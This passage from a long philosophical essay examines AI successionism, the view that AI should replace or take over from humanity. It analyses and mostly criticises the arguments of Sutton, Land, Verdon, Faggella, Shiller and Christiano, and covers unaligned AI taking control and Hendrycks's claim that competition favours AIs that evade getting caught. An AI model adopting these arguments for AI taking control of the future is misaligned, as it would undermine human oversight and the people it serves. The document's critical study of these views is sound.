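Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four premises and with the conclusion, but he was still worried. This was consistent, because Sutton had just said that succession could turn out well or badly, and the premises only describe who will hold power, not whether that will be good.

*The future of AI*, the abstract of another talk by Sutton, presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". That conclusion does not follow from inevitability. Everyone who has lived to about 120 has died soon after, and transhumanists have never thought this a reason to embrace ageing. Someone who thinks an event is inevitable may have a practical reason not to fight it if fighting would make it worse, as when a defeated army surrenders, but that is not a reason to welcome it.

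Sutton needs a further premise, roughly that the universe is better when more intelligent beings run it, even if humans are worse off. He comes close to stating it. He asked Patel to set aside the human point of view and take the universe's, which he said has passed through four great stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed beings. In remarks relayed by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he called humans the most interesting part of the universe at present but said he could imagine a time when they no longer were. He thought their end would be OK if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

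People often leave such a premise unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about 43 per cent of their value judgements implicit, compared with 5 per cent of their forecasts. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen and why. In one pair that the study compares closely, both men assumed that human extinction would be unacceptable. Sutton is unusual because he accepts much of the pessimists' forecast but disagrees with them about how good or bad that outcome would be.

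The four stages do not defend the missing premise, because they are ordered by time and a later stage can be worse than an earlier one. If every star eventually burns out, the last stage of the universe will be darkness. Hendrycks reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another leading AI scientist, finds "beauty, grandeur, and greatness" in being a tiny part of a universe that is becoming more complex. But the galaxies of puppets in Soares's parable are also extremely complex, and nobody is there to find them beautiful. Accelerationists instead try to defend the premise with physics, by appealing to thermodynamics.

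Sutton's question about subservience suggests a different and much more attractive premise, that it is wrong to keep intelligent beings as servants. This premise should make Moravec's voters uncomfortable, since they keep superior minds in bondage and design them to like it. But it gives no reason to create such beings in the first place. Hendrycks recommends that for now people avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights. Anyone who followed this advice would have no such servants to free, though it is hard to know which AIs it covers.

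### What evolution selects for

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes the missing premise. He thinks people like Page and Sutton confuse evolution with progress, and progress with goodness. Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, they pass on their features, and some features help them spread, so it favors whatever spreads, whether or not it is good. It left humans with an appetite for sugar that makes them ill and a tendency to distrust strangers. People rely on social norms and laws to restrain some of what it produced.

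Sutton could answer that this describes the past. He told Patel that the universe is moving from replication, in which parents copy what they do not understand, to design. But Hendrycks's three conditions also apply to designed things. Companies sell many different AIs, copy the ones that succeed and drop the others. Moravec accepted this in 1994, when he wrote that even for superintelligences that redesign themselves, "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

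Hendrycks also predicts that the winning AIs will be selfish, but this claim is less convincing. Selective breeding has made dogs mostly friendly to people, because people chose which dogs would breed. Customers and regulators could do the same with AI as long as they decide which systems get copied. Hendrycks expects competition to take that decision away from them. He argues that a company whose AI obeys the law will lose business to a company whose AI merely avoids getting caught.

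Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, which includes AIs that are kind to one another but indifferent to humans. A successionist might be content with those. His better argument for successionists is that selection may be bad for the heirs too. Species in an arms race put energy into claws, shells and poisons, and often end up no better off than their ancestors. AIs in permanent competition could suffer in the same way. So even someone who only wants the successors to have good lives has a reason to control which successors win.

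Hendrycks grants, for the sake of argument, that AIs will settle the universe. He replies that delay would lose at most a few colonised galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk that haste ruins everything. He cites Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, whose calculation works the same way. The argument is even stronger against Sutton than against Bostrom, because if succession is inevitable, a fifty-year delay cannot prevent it, and the universe will still be there to settle. Only people who want superintelligence to save their own lives have a real reason to hurry, and Sutton does not base his case on them.

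### Choosing the machines as kin

Sutton's best reply is that AI is a human product and that we decide how to regard it. He told Patel that we could call the machines our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or we could say that they are not us and be horrified. He thought this was a choice, though he found it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be one.

This reply has some merit. Adoptive parents love children who do not carry their genes, and people care about students, readers and institutions that will outlive them. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asks readers to imagine a famous author whose only child dislikes her and rejects all her beliefs, while strangers write to say that her books changed their lives. It is not obvious whether she should think of her child or these readers as her heirs. The reply also lets Sutton answer the charge of humanism,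 because he can say who may inherit without assuming a fixed human nature or special human worth.

Patel replied that kinship does not make an heir safe. The Nazis were human, yet we would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, trying to raise them to be honest and refuse to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel said that parents manage without them, and Sutton largely agreed.

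Kinship is also of little use to us unless it is mutual, and deciding to love a machine as a child does not make it love us. Hendrycks notes that humans are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Parents also normally live out their lives while their children take over. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* goes too far the other way in classing Sutton as a collaborationist, because the term assumes that AI is an enemy, which is the point in dispute.

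How far machines count as our offspring probably depends on what they inherit from us, which for Moravec was culture. By that measure, a chatbot trained on billions of pages of human writing can fairly plausibly be called a relative. But Sutton thinks learning from human data is a limited method, and he wants AI to learn from its own experience. He and a former student have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously in this way "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* puts it. Children learn from experience too, and Sutton's agents might learn a good deal from living among people, but they would inherit less of the culture Moravec hoped to pass on than the systems Sutton wants to replace do.

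Near the end of the interview, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary, and Arendt would have agreed. But change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and he had said earlier that succession was sure to happen. He had also suggested that people should be less anxious about losing control to AI because most of them have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. Someone who wants change to be voluntary could just as well see that lack of influence as something wrong with how people already live.

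## Effective accelerationism and the Worthy Successor movement

Sutton thinks nobody can steer AI because people want too many different things. Accelerationists instead say that markets and machines, or even the universe, are already heading towards greater intelligence, and that people should speed this up. Journalists often group effective accelerationism, the best-known branch, with Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor movement, because both look forward to a future that humans do not run. But effective accelerationists want AI developed quickly and distrust regulators, while Faggella wants governments to coordinate before anybody builds a superintelligence.

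### Land's runaway process

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, built his theory on feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating off in a room that is too warm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, and the noise grows until something limits it. Land thinks capitalism also runs on positive feedback, because profits pay for better machines, which make larger profits, which pay for still better machines.

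Many economists would accept this as a rough description of growth. Land adds that the process has no purpose beyond its own continuation. People think they use markets and machines to get what they want, but in his account their wants only keep the process going. In *Machinic Desire* (1993) he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. He meant that the process looks from the inside as though its final product were pulling it along, not that it involves literal time travel. In *Meltdown*, a year later, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

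Ellul would have recognised most of this from his own account of technique. He and Land differ on what drives technology, since Ellul thought technique had come to dominate capitalist and communist countries alike, whereas Land's process depends on markets. Both think technology is autonomous, but Ellul called the outcome a loss of freedom, while Land sides with the machines.

Land doesn't claim that people will be better off, so nobody can accuse him of hiding the harm. But he still needs to give readers a reason to support acceleration, because people who expect it to destroy them would otherwise have none.

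Land came closest to giving a reason in 2013, when he attacked Yudkowsky's view that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Land argued that a machine able to improve itself would come to value intelligence above any arbitrary goal its makers had given it, such as producing paperclips. A paperclip machine would want more intelligence in order to make more paperclips, but it need not value intelligence for its own sake, just as a student who learns Latin to become a priest may never love Latin. Even if Land is right, a machine that valued only its own intelligence would have no reason to value anyone else.

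### Verdon and the second law

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 and promoted it on X under the name Based Beff Jezos. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel quotes him calling it a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He bases this faith on thermodynamics.

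A one-kilogram weight that falls one metre into mud releases about ten joules of heat. The laws of motion would allow the mud to cool down and throw the weight back up, but nobody has ever seen this happen. Physicists can estimate how unlikely it is:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The fall is therefore more than e^(2 × 10²¹) times as likely as its reversal.

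Changes that release a lot of heat are thus very hard to undo. In 2013 Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this result to study how living things copy themselves. He later suggested that matter constantly disturbed by a source of energy, such as sunlight, may drift into arrangements that absorb and release energy well, because it seldom drifts back. Verdon extends the idea to civilisations, markets and AI. Intelligent systems find more usable energy than unintelligent ones, so he thinks the universe favours them and that people should too. He wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they control. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and a civilisation that captured all the sun's output would have about 4 × 10²⁶.

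England's suggestion is reasonable, though physicists still argue about how much of life it explains. Verdon's extension has a more basic problem, because the formula compares a process with its own reversal, which isn't enough to predict which of two different processes will happen. That also depends on how stable each result is and how easily matter can reach it. A forest fire releases heat much faster than a growing forest does, but it doesn't follow that every forest will burn.

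The physics also gives no reason to choose one course of action over another, because nobody can break the second law of thermodynamics. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence gives off heat, and so does the data centre she wants to close. If the universe has a will in this sense, nobody can disobey it, so nobody needs to be told to follow it. The Kardashev scale doesn't measure whether anyone's life is good, and the joyless civilisation of enclosed stars that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would rank very near the top.

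### The same description with the opposite verdict

Verdon and Land both describe technology as Ellul did but judge it the opposite way. Verdon makes the description stronger by tracing the direction of history to a law of physics, while Ellul allowed that people might prove his forecast wrong.

This is awkward for a movement that recruits supporters, because acceleration that will happen anyway does not require them. If regulators could stop it, then human choices do steer technology and the thesis is false. The best reply is that people can change the timing but not the direction. Marx wrote similarly in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it may choose to lessen the pangs instead of shortening them, for example by spending an extra thirty years on safety,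 and still expect the same outcome.

Many people who use the e/acc label don't accept this theory. The investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 that named Verdon's pseudonym and Land among his "patron saints" and borrowed Land's idea of a machine made of technology and capital, but he insisted that this machine works for people and is good for them. In Feenberg's terms, Andreessen treats technology as a tool, which is close to the reverse of what Land meant. Vox also reports that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples suggest enthusiasm for fast technology, but they don't show that Andreessen, Tan or Altman would accept the end of humanity.

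Verdon's position is more radical. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to him whether intelligence runs on cells or on chips. Many transhumanists would agree, including More, but the person he imagines replacing their neurons one at a time survives the process. Someone who is indifferent to the substrate is a successionist only if they are also indifferent to whether the people now alive survive the change.

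Vox argues that the successionists are gaining political power and have links to the authoritarian right. It points to investors who want to found independent cities or "network states" outside the control of democratic governments. Land is a convincing example, since he wrote a long attack on democracy, *The Dark Enlightenment*, in 2012. The article's other examples are less convincing. It includes Musk because of his plans for space colonies, although he objected when Larry Page welcomed digital heirs. Wanting to escape democratic government is serious, but a person can want that and still care very much about the survival of human beings, or at least some of them.

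### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella, who does market research on AI, writes in his essay *A Worthy Successor* that his goal is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This is control successionism, since the successor would rule whether or not people survive. He also holds the experiential form, because he expects the successor's life to be worth far more than ours.

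Faggella's theory of value starts from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that everything strives to go on existing. Faggella uses "potentia" for all the powers that help a thing do so, such as a snail's shell, a hawk's eyesight, or human language. Evolution has repeatedly produced powers that earlier creatures could not have imagined, and some of these brought new kinds of value. A sea snail could not have imagined friendship or mathematics, and Faggella thinks most of what could be valuable is likewise beyond our imagination.

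A worthy successor must therefore be conscious, and it must keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience without any fixed limit. Faggella calls this second condition autopoiesis, a word biologists coined for the way a living cell continually produces itself.

These conditions exclude some of the worst futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The galaxies of puppet shows fail the first condition because nobody there is conscious, and the galaxies of tiny brains fixed at maximum pleasure fail the second because nothing new ever happens in them. But neither condition covers how the successor should treat people, so a machine that was conscious, inventive and cruel would satisfy both.

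Potentia also includes things that nobody should want more of. A bacterium that becomes resistant to antibiotics gains a power that helps it survive, and so does a dictator who builds a better secret police. Faggella is right that new kinds of value need new capacities, as music needed hearing, but that doesn't mean new capacities usually bring new value. He needs a standard other than potentia to tell good capacities from bad ones.

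His essay *Muses, not Sirens* shows what can happen without one. In it, Faggella considers how men should use AI partners and favors those that would make them work harder and concentrate better. A man who thought of his wife this way would have misunderstood something about marriage, even if he got a lot done. Faggella could answer that he was advising people about software, not defining love. But if love is valuable mainly for what it helps people achieve, a drug that made them equally productive would be just as good.

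### Coordination before creation

In John Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella sets out a matrix of positions on AI. One axis is where intelligence should go. Preservation keeps humanity much as it is, progression allows some enhancement, and ascension leads to posthuman minds. The other axis is how to get there, by control, collaboration or openness. Verdon combines ascension with openness. Faggella also favours ascension in the long run but wants to reach it by collaboration, with international agreement on what people should build and who may build it.

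He wants the agreement first because he expects a race between companies or countries to produce whatever AI wins, and thinks that AI would probably be unworthy. On the London Futurists podcast, he discussed what he calls the political singularity, the moment when the public realises that whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions, matters more than any other political question.

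| | Land | Verdon | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is feared? | Very little | Regulation and stagnation | A race that produces an unworthy AI |
| Who counts as an heir? | Whatever the process builds | More intelligent systems, on any substrate | An AI that is conscious and keeps gaining new powers |
| Does technology follow its own course? | Yes | Yes, though people can slow it | Humans cannot rule forever, but can choose what follows |
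| What must survive? | Nothing human | Growth in intelligence and energy use | Consciousness and open-ended development |
| What does delay cost? | It postpones the inevitable | Lost growth, and perhaps decline | Little, if it makes a worthy successor more likely |

Given his answer to the last question, Faggella could sign the same treaty as Yudkowsky, at least for some decades. The two also agree that today's AI companies are not building a good successor. But Yudkowsky wants time to make a machine that will be kind to people, whereas Faggella wants it for making one that deserves to replace them.

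Coordination could also prevent the successor Faggella hopes for. Most people would presumably vote against being replaced, so a world that let the public decide would probably refuse to build one. He may expect people to change their minds after a long debate, as they have about many other things. If they do not, he must either accept their refusal or let a minority go ahead without them. Accepting it would honour Arendt's demand that everyone have a say but would mean giving up the successor.

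His podcast, The Trajectory, asks leaders in technology, policy and research what should come after humanity, and its guests do not all want what he wants. In *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees presents humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligence. The condition in the title is important because nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. Joe Carlsmith gives a milder answer in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. His successor is a whole civilisation, and people could still belong to it.

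### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and think tanks that influence US government AI policy.

Faggella asked the audience whether it wanted to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared humanity to a torch and consciousness to the flame it carries, which he said may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He suggested that if an AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, we should perhaps let it. The audience applauded loudly.

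The comparison makes the conclusion seem easier to justify than it is. A runner who passes a flame to another torch can put the old one down because a torch has no interest in staying lit, but a person is conscious as well as a carrier of consciousness. If every human died and a machine went on having experiences, those people's experiences would have ended. Faggella could reply that the new experiences would be better, but he would then be weighing some lives against others, a trade-off that the comparison to a single flame leaves out.

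One of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony. They disagreed with one another, and some did not call themselves successionists. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human text. Moravec's argument about culture is very similar and has the same gap, since a library also preserves the human spirit in this sense, but few people would consider that a reason not to mind dying.

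The organisers admitted the reporter on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Her readers know which companies the guests worked for, but not how senior they were, how many came from each company, or whether they agreed with Faggella. Carson's presence shows that some did not. The conversation on the balcony is good evidence that at least one person at a large AI company sincerely holds the extreme view and was willing to tell a journalist so. It isn't evidence of how common the view is among his colleagues, because Faggella chose the guests. Vox calls successionism highly influential, but the symposium alone doesn't establish this.

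### The plastic forest

In 2026, a blogger who opposes successionism offered a test in which you are walking through a forest and meet someone who says a much better forest is possible. You like the greenness, the birds and the smell. He can build plastic plants that are greener and drones that sing better than birds. When you say you like real plants, he asks exactly what you like about them and promises more of each thing you mention. If you still object, he accuses you of depriving future generations of plants that are far more plantlike than yours.

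The story shows that a list of someone's reasons for loving something is usually incomplete. A builder who maximises everything on the list may destroy something nobody thought to write down. The same could happen to love or meaning, which are harder to describe than a forest.

One reader replied that a plastic forest is just a bad forest, and that the blogger had not tried to imagine a good one. The reader's good forest would have trees as tall as redwoods, with natural handholds for climbing and worms and slugs in the soil on their high branches. It would also have peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, bears that never attacked anyone, and no mosquitoes. The reader added that human interference has already shaped today's American forests. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old redwood forest on the west coast, and a fungus has almost wiped out the American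 chestnut in the east.

This reply is convincing about forests. Someone who loves them can want to improve them, and may have no good reason to prefer the forest that loggers happened to leave behind. But the improved forest is still made of living trees, and the person who wants it knows and likes forests. The nearest human equivalent is the transhumanist goal of a world of healthier, longer-lived and cleverer people. The same reader would also not want to replace every forest on earth with the new kind, because variety is valuable, whereas a successor that took humanity's place would leave no humans alongside it.

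The forest also differs from humanity because people value it mostly as visitors, and they would survive its replacement with plastic. If AI replaced humanity, no people would be left, so the loss would be much greater than the story suggests. But a conscious AI might enjoy its life a great deal, while plastic plants enjoy nothing. The story is therefore a better argument against unconscious successors than against the kind Faggella wants.

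### Quantities that go wrong at the maximum

The same blogger complained that people in technology often name a single scientific quantity, such as complexity, as the source of all value. Maximising such a quantity leads to absurd results. One standard measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. English is fairly predictable, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that it carries roughly one bit of information per letter. Random letters and spaces carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits each. By this measure, a million random characters are more than four times as complex as a million characters of Shakespeare.

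Nobody wants to live in a universe that maximizes either entropy, which roughly measures disorder, or negentropy, the distance from maximum entropy. Entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a uniform gas, and negentropy is highest when everything is frozen in perfect order at absolute zero.

A successionist might look for a measure that is low for both extreme order and extreme randomness. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed one called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A crystal is shallow because a short program prints it quickly, and random letters are shallow because the program only has to copy them out. Living things, which took billions of years to evolve, are probably deep. But a machine that filled the solar system with the results of very long calculations would also be deep, and Bostrom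 gave a nearly identical machine as his example of an AI disaster. Given the argument against single quantities, anyone who proposes a measure has to show that it works, though the argument doesn't prove that every measure must fail.

Another reader defended Faggella by interpreting potentia as the open-ended growth of many different forms of life, in a way that respects the individuality of human beings. Such growth is not a quantity of this kind and has no maximum, so the argument about gas clouds does not apply to it. On this interpretation, the question is what sort of process should shape the future, and how much of it should be democratic or decentralised, rather than whether humans or AIs should win.

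The reader was careful not to speak for Faggella, and the reading is probably too generous to him. His two conditions do not include respect for individual humans, and adding it would change his view a great deal. A process that respected people would not push them aside for something more impressive. It might still end with very few humans if, over many generations, most chose to become something else. Without this added condition, potentia avoids an absurd maximum only because nobody has said how to measure it.

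### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2025 that successionism spreads because it makes people feel better. One source of distress he describes is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. An engineer at an AI company may believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, that she is helping to build it, and that she is a good person. Kulveit also lists other tensions. People are sad to think of their skills becoming useless and frightened by the thought of extinction. They want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from two centuries of medicine and industry that progress is usually good.

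The engineer may relieve these tensions by telling herself that the risk is small, or that it's better for careful people to build the machine than for careless ones. Successionism relieves nearly all of them at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, then she is a heroine, the future is good, and nobody could have stopped it. Kulveit thinks people keep recombining old ideas until some combination fits a need like this, and he expects that combination to spread whether or not it is true. The old ideas he lists include contempt for human failings, the widening of moral concern to new groups, and claims to know where history is going. Chatbots may now help successionism spread, because those that persuade users that they are conscious can win protection and get copied.

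The explanation is plausible, and it resembles Anders's idea of Promethean shame, since both trace a theory about machines to a feeling about oneself. But it doesn't fit everybody. One reader objected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness Kulveit describes, because they had always assumed progress is good. A survey could help settle this. If Kulveit is right, belief in succession should be more common among people who build AI and also think it dangerous than among equally well-informed people who do neither.

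Even a perfect account of people's motives for believing in successionism would not show that it is false, because people can have such motives for believing something true. Kulveit says he is explaining why the idea spreads, not assessing whether it is true, and he gives his reasons for rejecting it separately.

People can also give unflattering explanations for the beliefs of Kulveit's own side. Some critics say that warnings about AI appeal to people who like to think they know a hugely important secret. One of Kulveit's readers wondered whether a very high estimate of the danger might also be comforting, because further bad news can then hardly hurt. Such explanations can't refute a belief, because people can give them both for the claim that AI should replace humanity and for the claim that it should not, and one of those has to be right.

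Kulveit's account can reduce the weight we give to other people's agreement. Suppose a third of the engineers at a company would accept successionism if it were true, because they followed the arguments, and a third would accept it if it were false, because it eased their consciences. Then the fact that a third accept it is not evidence for or against it. Someone impressed by the applause in New York should be less impressed, but should not become more confident that Faggella is wrong.

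One person who replied to Kulveit said he did not work in AI and had no guilty conscience to ease. He argued that people will sooner or later discover easy ways to destroy themselves, with or without AI, and that a powerful AI would at least outlive them. His argument depends on how likely that discovery is, whether people could protect themselves in time, and whether the surviving machine would be worth having, and his motives don't help answer any of these questions.

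## Philosophical arguments for accepting AI successors

Kulveit's theory about why people like successionism does not settle whether they should. A few philosophers and AI researchers have argued for all or part of successionism without relying on destiny or thermodynamics, and they state their assumptions clearly enough for a reader to test each one.

### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should eventually arrange their own extinction so that artificial creatures can have the planet. His argument has five steps:

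1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. It will be fairly easy to build them without human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so their lives could be much better than ours.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
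4. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when it alters which individuals come to exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to the people alive at the time, for instance if each generation were much smaller than the one before.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He leaves open whether people would have a duty to bring about the change or whether doing so would merely be decent. He also accepts that a right to reproductive freedom may allow anyone who wants human children to have them. He is therefore recommending the change more than planning it, since humanity would not die out if enough people used that right.

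Shiller assumes the first two steps without trying to prove them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny something very close to the second, since they think nobody knows how to choose what an AI will care about. Someone who agrees with them could accept all of Shiller's ethics and still oppose every AI project now under way.

Shiller does argue for the fourth step. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century and leaves its descendants a much hotter world. The policy also changes where people live and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the heat would never have been born without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people think the policy is wrong anyway, and Shiller concludes that we can have a reason to prefer a better-off population to a worse-off one even when they consist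 of different individuals. He sees no good way to claim that we have this kind of reason not to lower the well-being of future generations but never have one to raise it. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

He does not consider a position between the two, that we owe future generations lives that are good enough. On this view, the coal policy is wrong if it leaves people with miserable lives, but having human children who will probably live fairly well breaks no duty, even if artificial creatures would live better. However, this duty does not explain why most people would see some reason for a couple to wait a month to conceive if they would then have a much healthier child, even though it would be a different child. A defender of the position can admit that reason and say that it is weak enough for other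 things people care about to outweigh it.

### Counting lives with and without people

A small example shows how much depends on the way we count. In it, each life scores from 0 (barely worth living) to 100 (as good as a life can be). In the next century, the earth could support ten billion more humans with lives worth 60 points each. Alternatively, it could support twenty billion artificial creatures, which would use half the resources per head, with lives worth 90 points each. The eight billion people alive when the change to artificial creatures begins would each lose 10 points, because many of them wanted children or grandchildren.

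| Billions of points | Humans continue | Artificial creatures replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Change for people already alive | 0 | −80 |
| Well-being of those who live later | 600 | 1,800 |
| Total | 600 | 1,720 |

An impersonal view adds up the well-being in each outcome regardless of whose it is, and replacement has a much higher total. On the person-affecting view, which Bostrom used in his timing paper, the creatures who never come to exist lose nothing. Only the first row then matters, and replacement is a loss of 80 billion points, even if each artificial life is worth a million points.

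A compromise between the two views doesn't help humanity much. Suppose we give the well-being of possible beings a tenth of the weight we give that of existing people. Replacement then gains 120 billion points and loses 80 billion. The loss exceeds the gain only if the weight is below about 7 per cent, or below 1 per cent if the new population lasts for ten centuries.

Doubt about consciousness makes more difference. If the creatures feel nothing, their lives are worth nothing on this scale, so in the one-century example the chance that they are conscious must be at least 38 per cent for replacement to be the better choice. Shiller calls it very reasonable to think that we may never know whether a machine is conscious, but says that this does not affect the moral question. That is correct, but the uncertainty should lead people to wait for better evidence, because they could still choose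 to be replaced later, whereas extinction is irreversible.

The loss to the living could also be smaller than 10 points, or even become a benefit. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If so, even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to create them. But that person has no reason to stop having human children, since the benefit comes from the new beings, not from having fewer humans.

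Shiller's third step determines whether humans have to be absent. Resources are scarce on a single planet, but Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster at about 10¹³. Leaving the sun to humans would take only one in ten trillion of those stars from the artificial creatures. The research organisation Forethought has published a similar proposal, in which present human values govern nearby space while AIs devote distant regions to whatever is most valuable. Shiller allows that people might keep a token number of humans for the sake of diversity, and in a settled galaxy that number could include everyone who wanted to stay human.

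A transhumanist would object that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to design a good creature from scratch than to repair a body that evolution did not design for repair, and that even perfect humans would need food and space. This is a fair reply to someone who relies on gene therapy, but it is weaker against More, whose imagined posthuman has replaced every neuron with a synthetic part and might need no more farmland than Shiller's creatures do. Copying a living brain may be much harder than building a new mind, but Shiller can't easily call it impossible, because his argument begins with the claim that we will be able to do artificially whatever neurons do.

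### Christiano's good successors

Shiller assumes that people will get the creatures they design. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what people should hope for if they don't. He used "aligned" in a narrow sense, to describe an AI that tries to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI might still do something wonderful with the universe, and he wanted to know which unaligned AIs would.

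Christiano considered an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must achieve more than nine tenths of the value that an aligned AI would. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, which would leave the average unaligned AI far short of this standard. But he was very unsure, and thought that further reflection could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

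Christiano warned against confusing the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so ought to be treated well, with the question of whether we should be glad for it to get whatever it wants. People who think of AIs as their children tend to answer yes to both, but he thought it equally realistic to compare an AI to a corporation. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies maximising some strange goal derived from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He also expected companies to make AIs that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic, which would make people who doubted them look like moral monsters even if they were right.

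He would be most content with AIs that came about in much the same way as we did. He has a strong intuition that the golden rule applies to aliens. If they were as likely as we are to build a good civilisation, he would find it hard to justify a serious risk of extinction just to keep the universe for ourselves. He then imagined a way to get such a successor, which he admitted was crazy. Engineers would simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and put them in charge. Because the newcomers would run on computers, they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, and ecological disasters would hardly threaten them.

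If every civilisation did this, they would be exchanging homes, and all of them would avoid the risk of building an AI that ruins everything. But a selfish civilisation could accept a new home and never offer one. To prevent this, Christiano proposed testing the simulated people first and handing over control only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would require ten times the resources. He added that we might be the ones being tested, which gives even a selfish person some reason to be generous.

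One reader objected that predicting what aliens will do when they hold real power might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that the simulators could rerun history under many conditions and watch what different groups did. That would help if the aliens did not know they were in a simulation, but any who suspected it would have a strong reason to behave well until the test ended.

Christiano still strongly preferred an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that was probably good, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. He thought the question of which AIs would be good successors deserved research as a backup plan, since hardly anyone had worked on it and it might prove easier than alignment. He argued that most questions in moral philosophy can wait until people have a safe AI to help them, but that this one cannot, and he guessed that it was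 the most important question in the field. How much it matters in practice depends on whether engineers who fail at alignment could still choose which kind of unaligned AI they get. If their training methods give them no such choice, an answer would only help them judge how bad the outcome was.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the low value that many utilitarians give to futures shaped by unaligned AIs. It attributes this low value largely to the stereotype of a machine that wants only paperclips, based partly on a Twitter poll. A poll of one person's followers is weak evidence, and Christiano's doubts did not rest on paperclips. But the essay is right that both sides bear the burden of proof. Someone who wants only to maximise well-being cannot assume that an unaligned AI would create fewer conscious minds than an aligned one,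 or less happy ones, nor can they assume the opposite. An AI indifferent to suffering might build enormous numbers of workers that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour, and that future would be worse than an empty one.

### Successors as insurance

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, recommend successors only for an emergency. They argue roughly as follows:

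1. Humans have great intrinsic value, and if nobody else in the universe has any, that value would end with life on earth.
2. Climate change, incurable viruses or some other slow disaster might one day make human extinction unavoidable.
3. Artificial successors could keep at least part of the value that would otherwise disappear.
4. We should therefore prepare them in advance.

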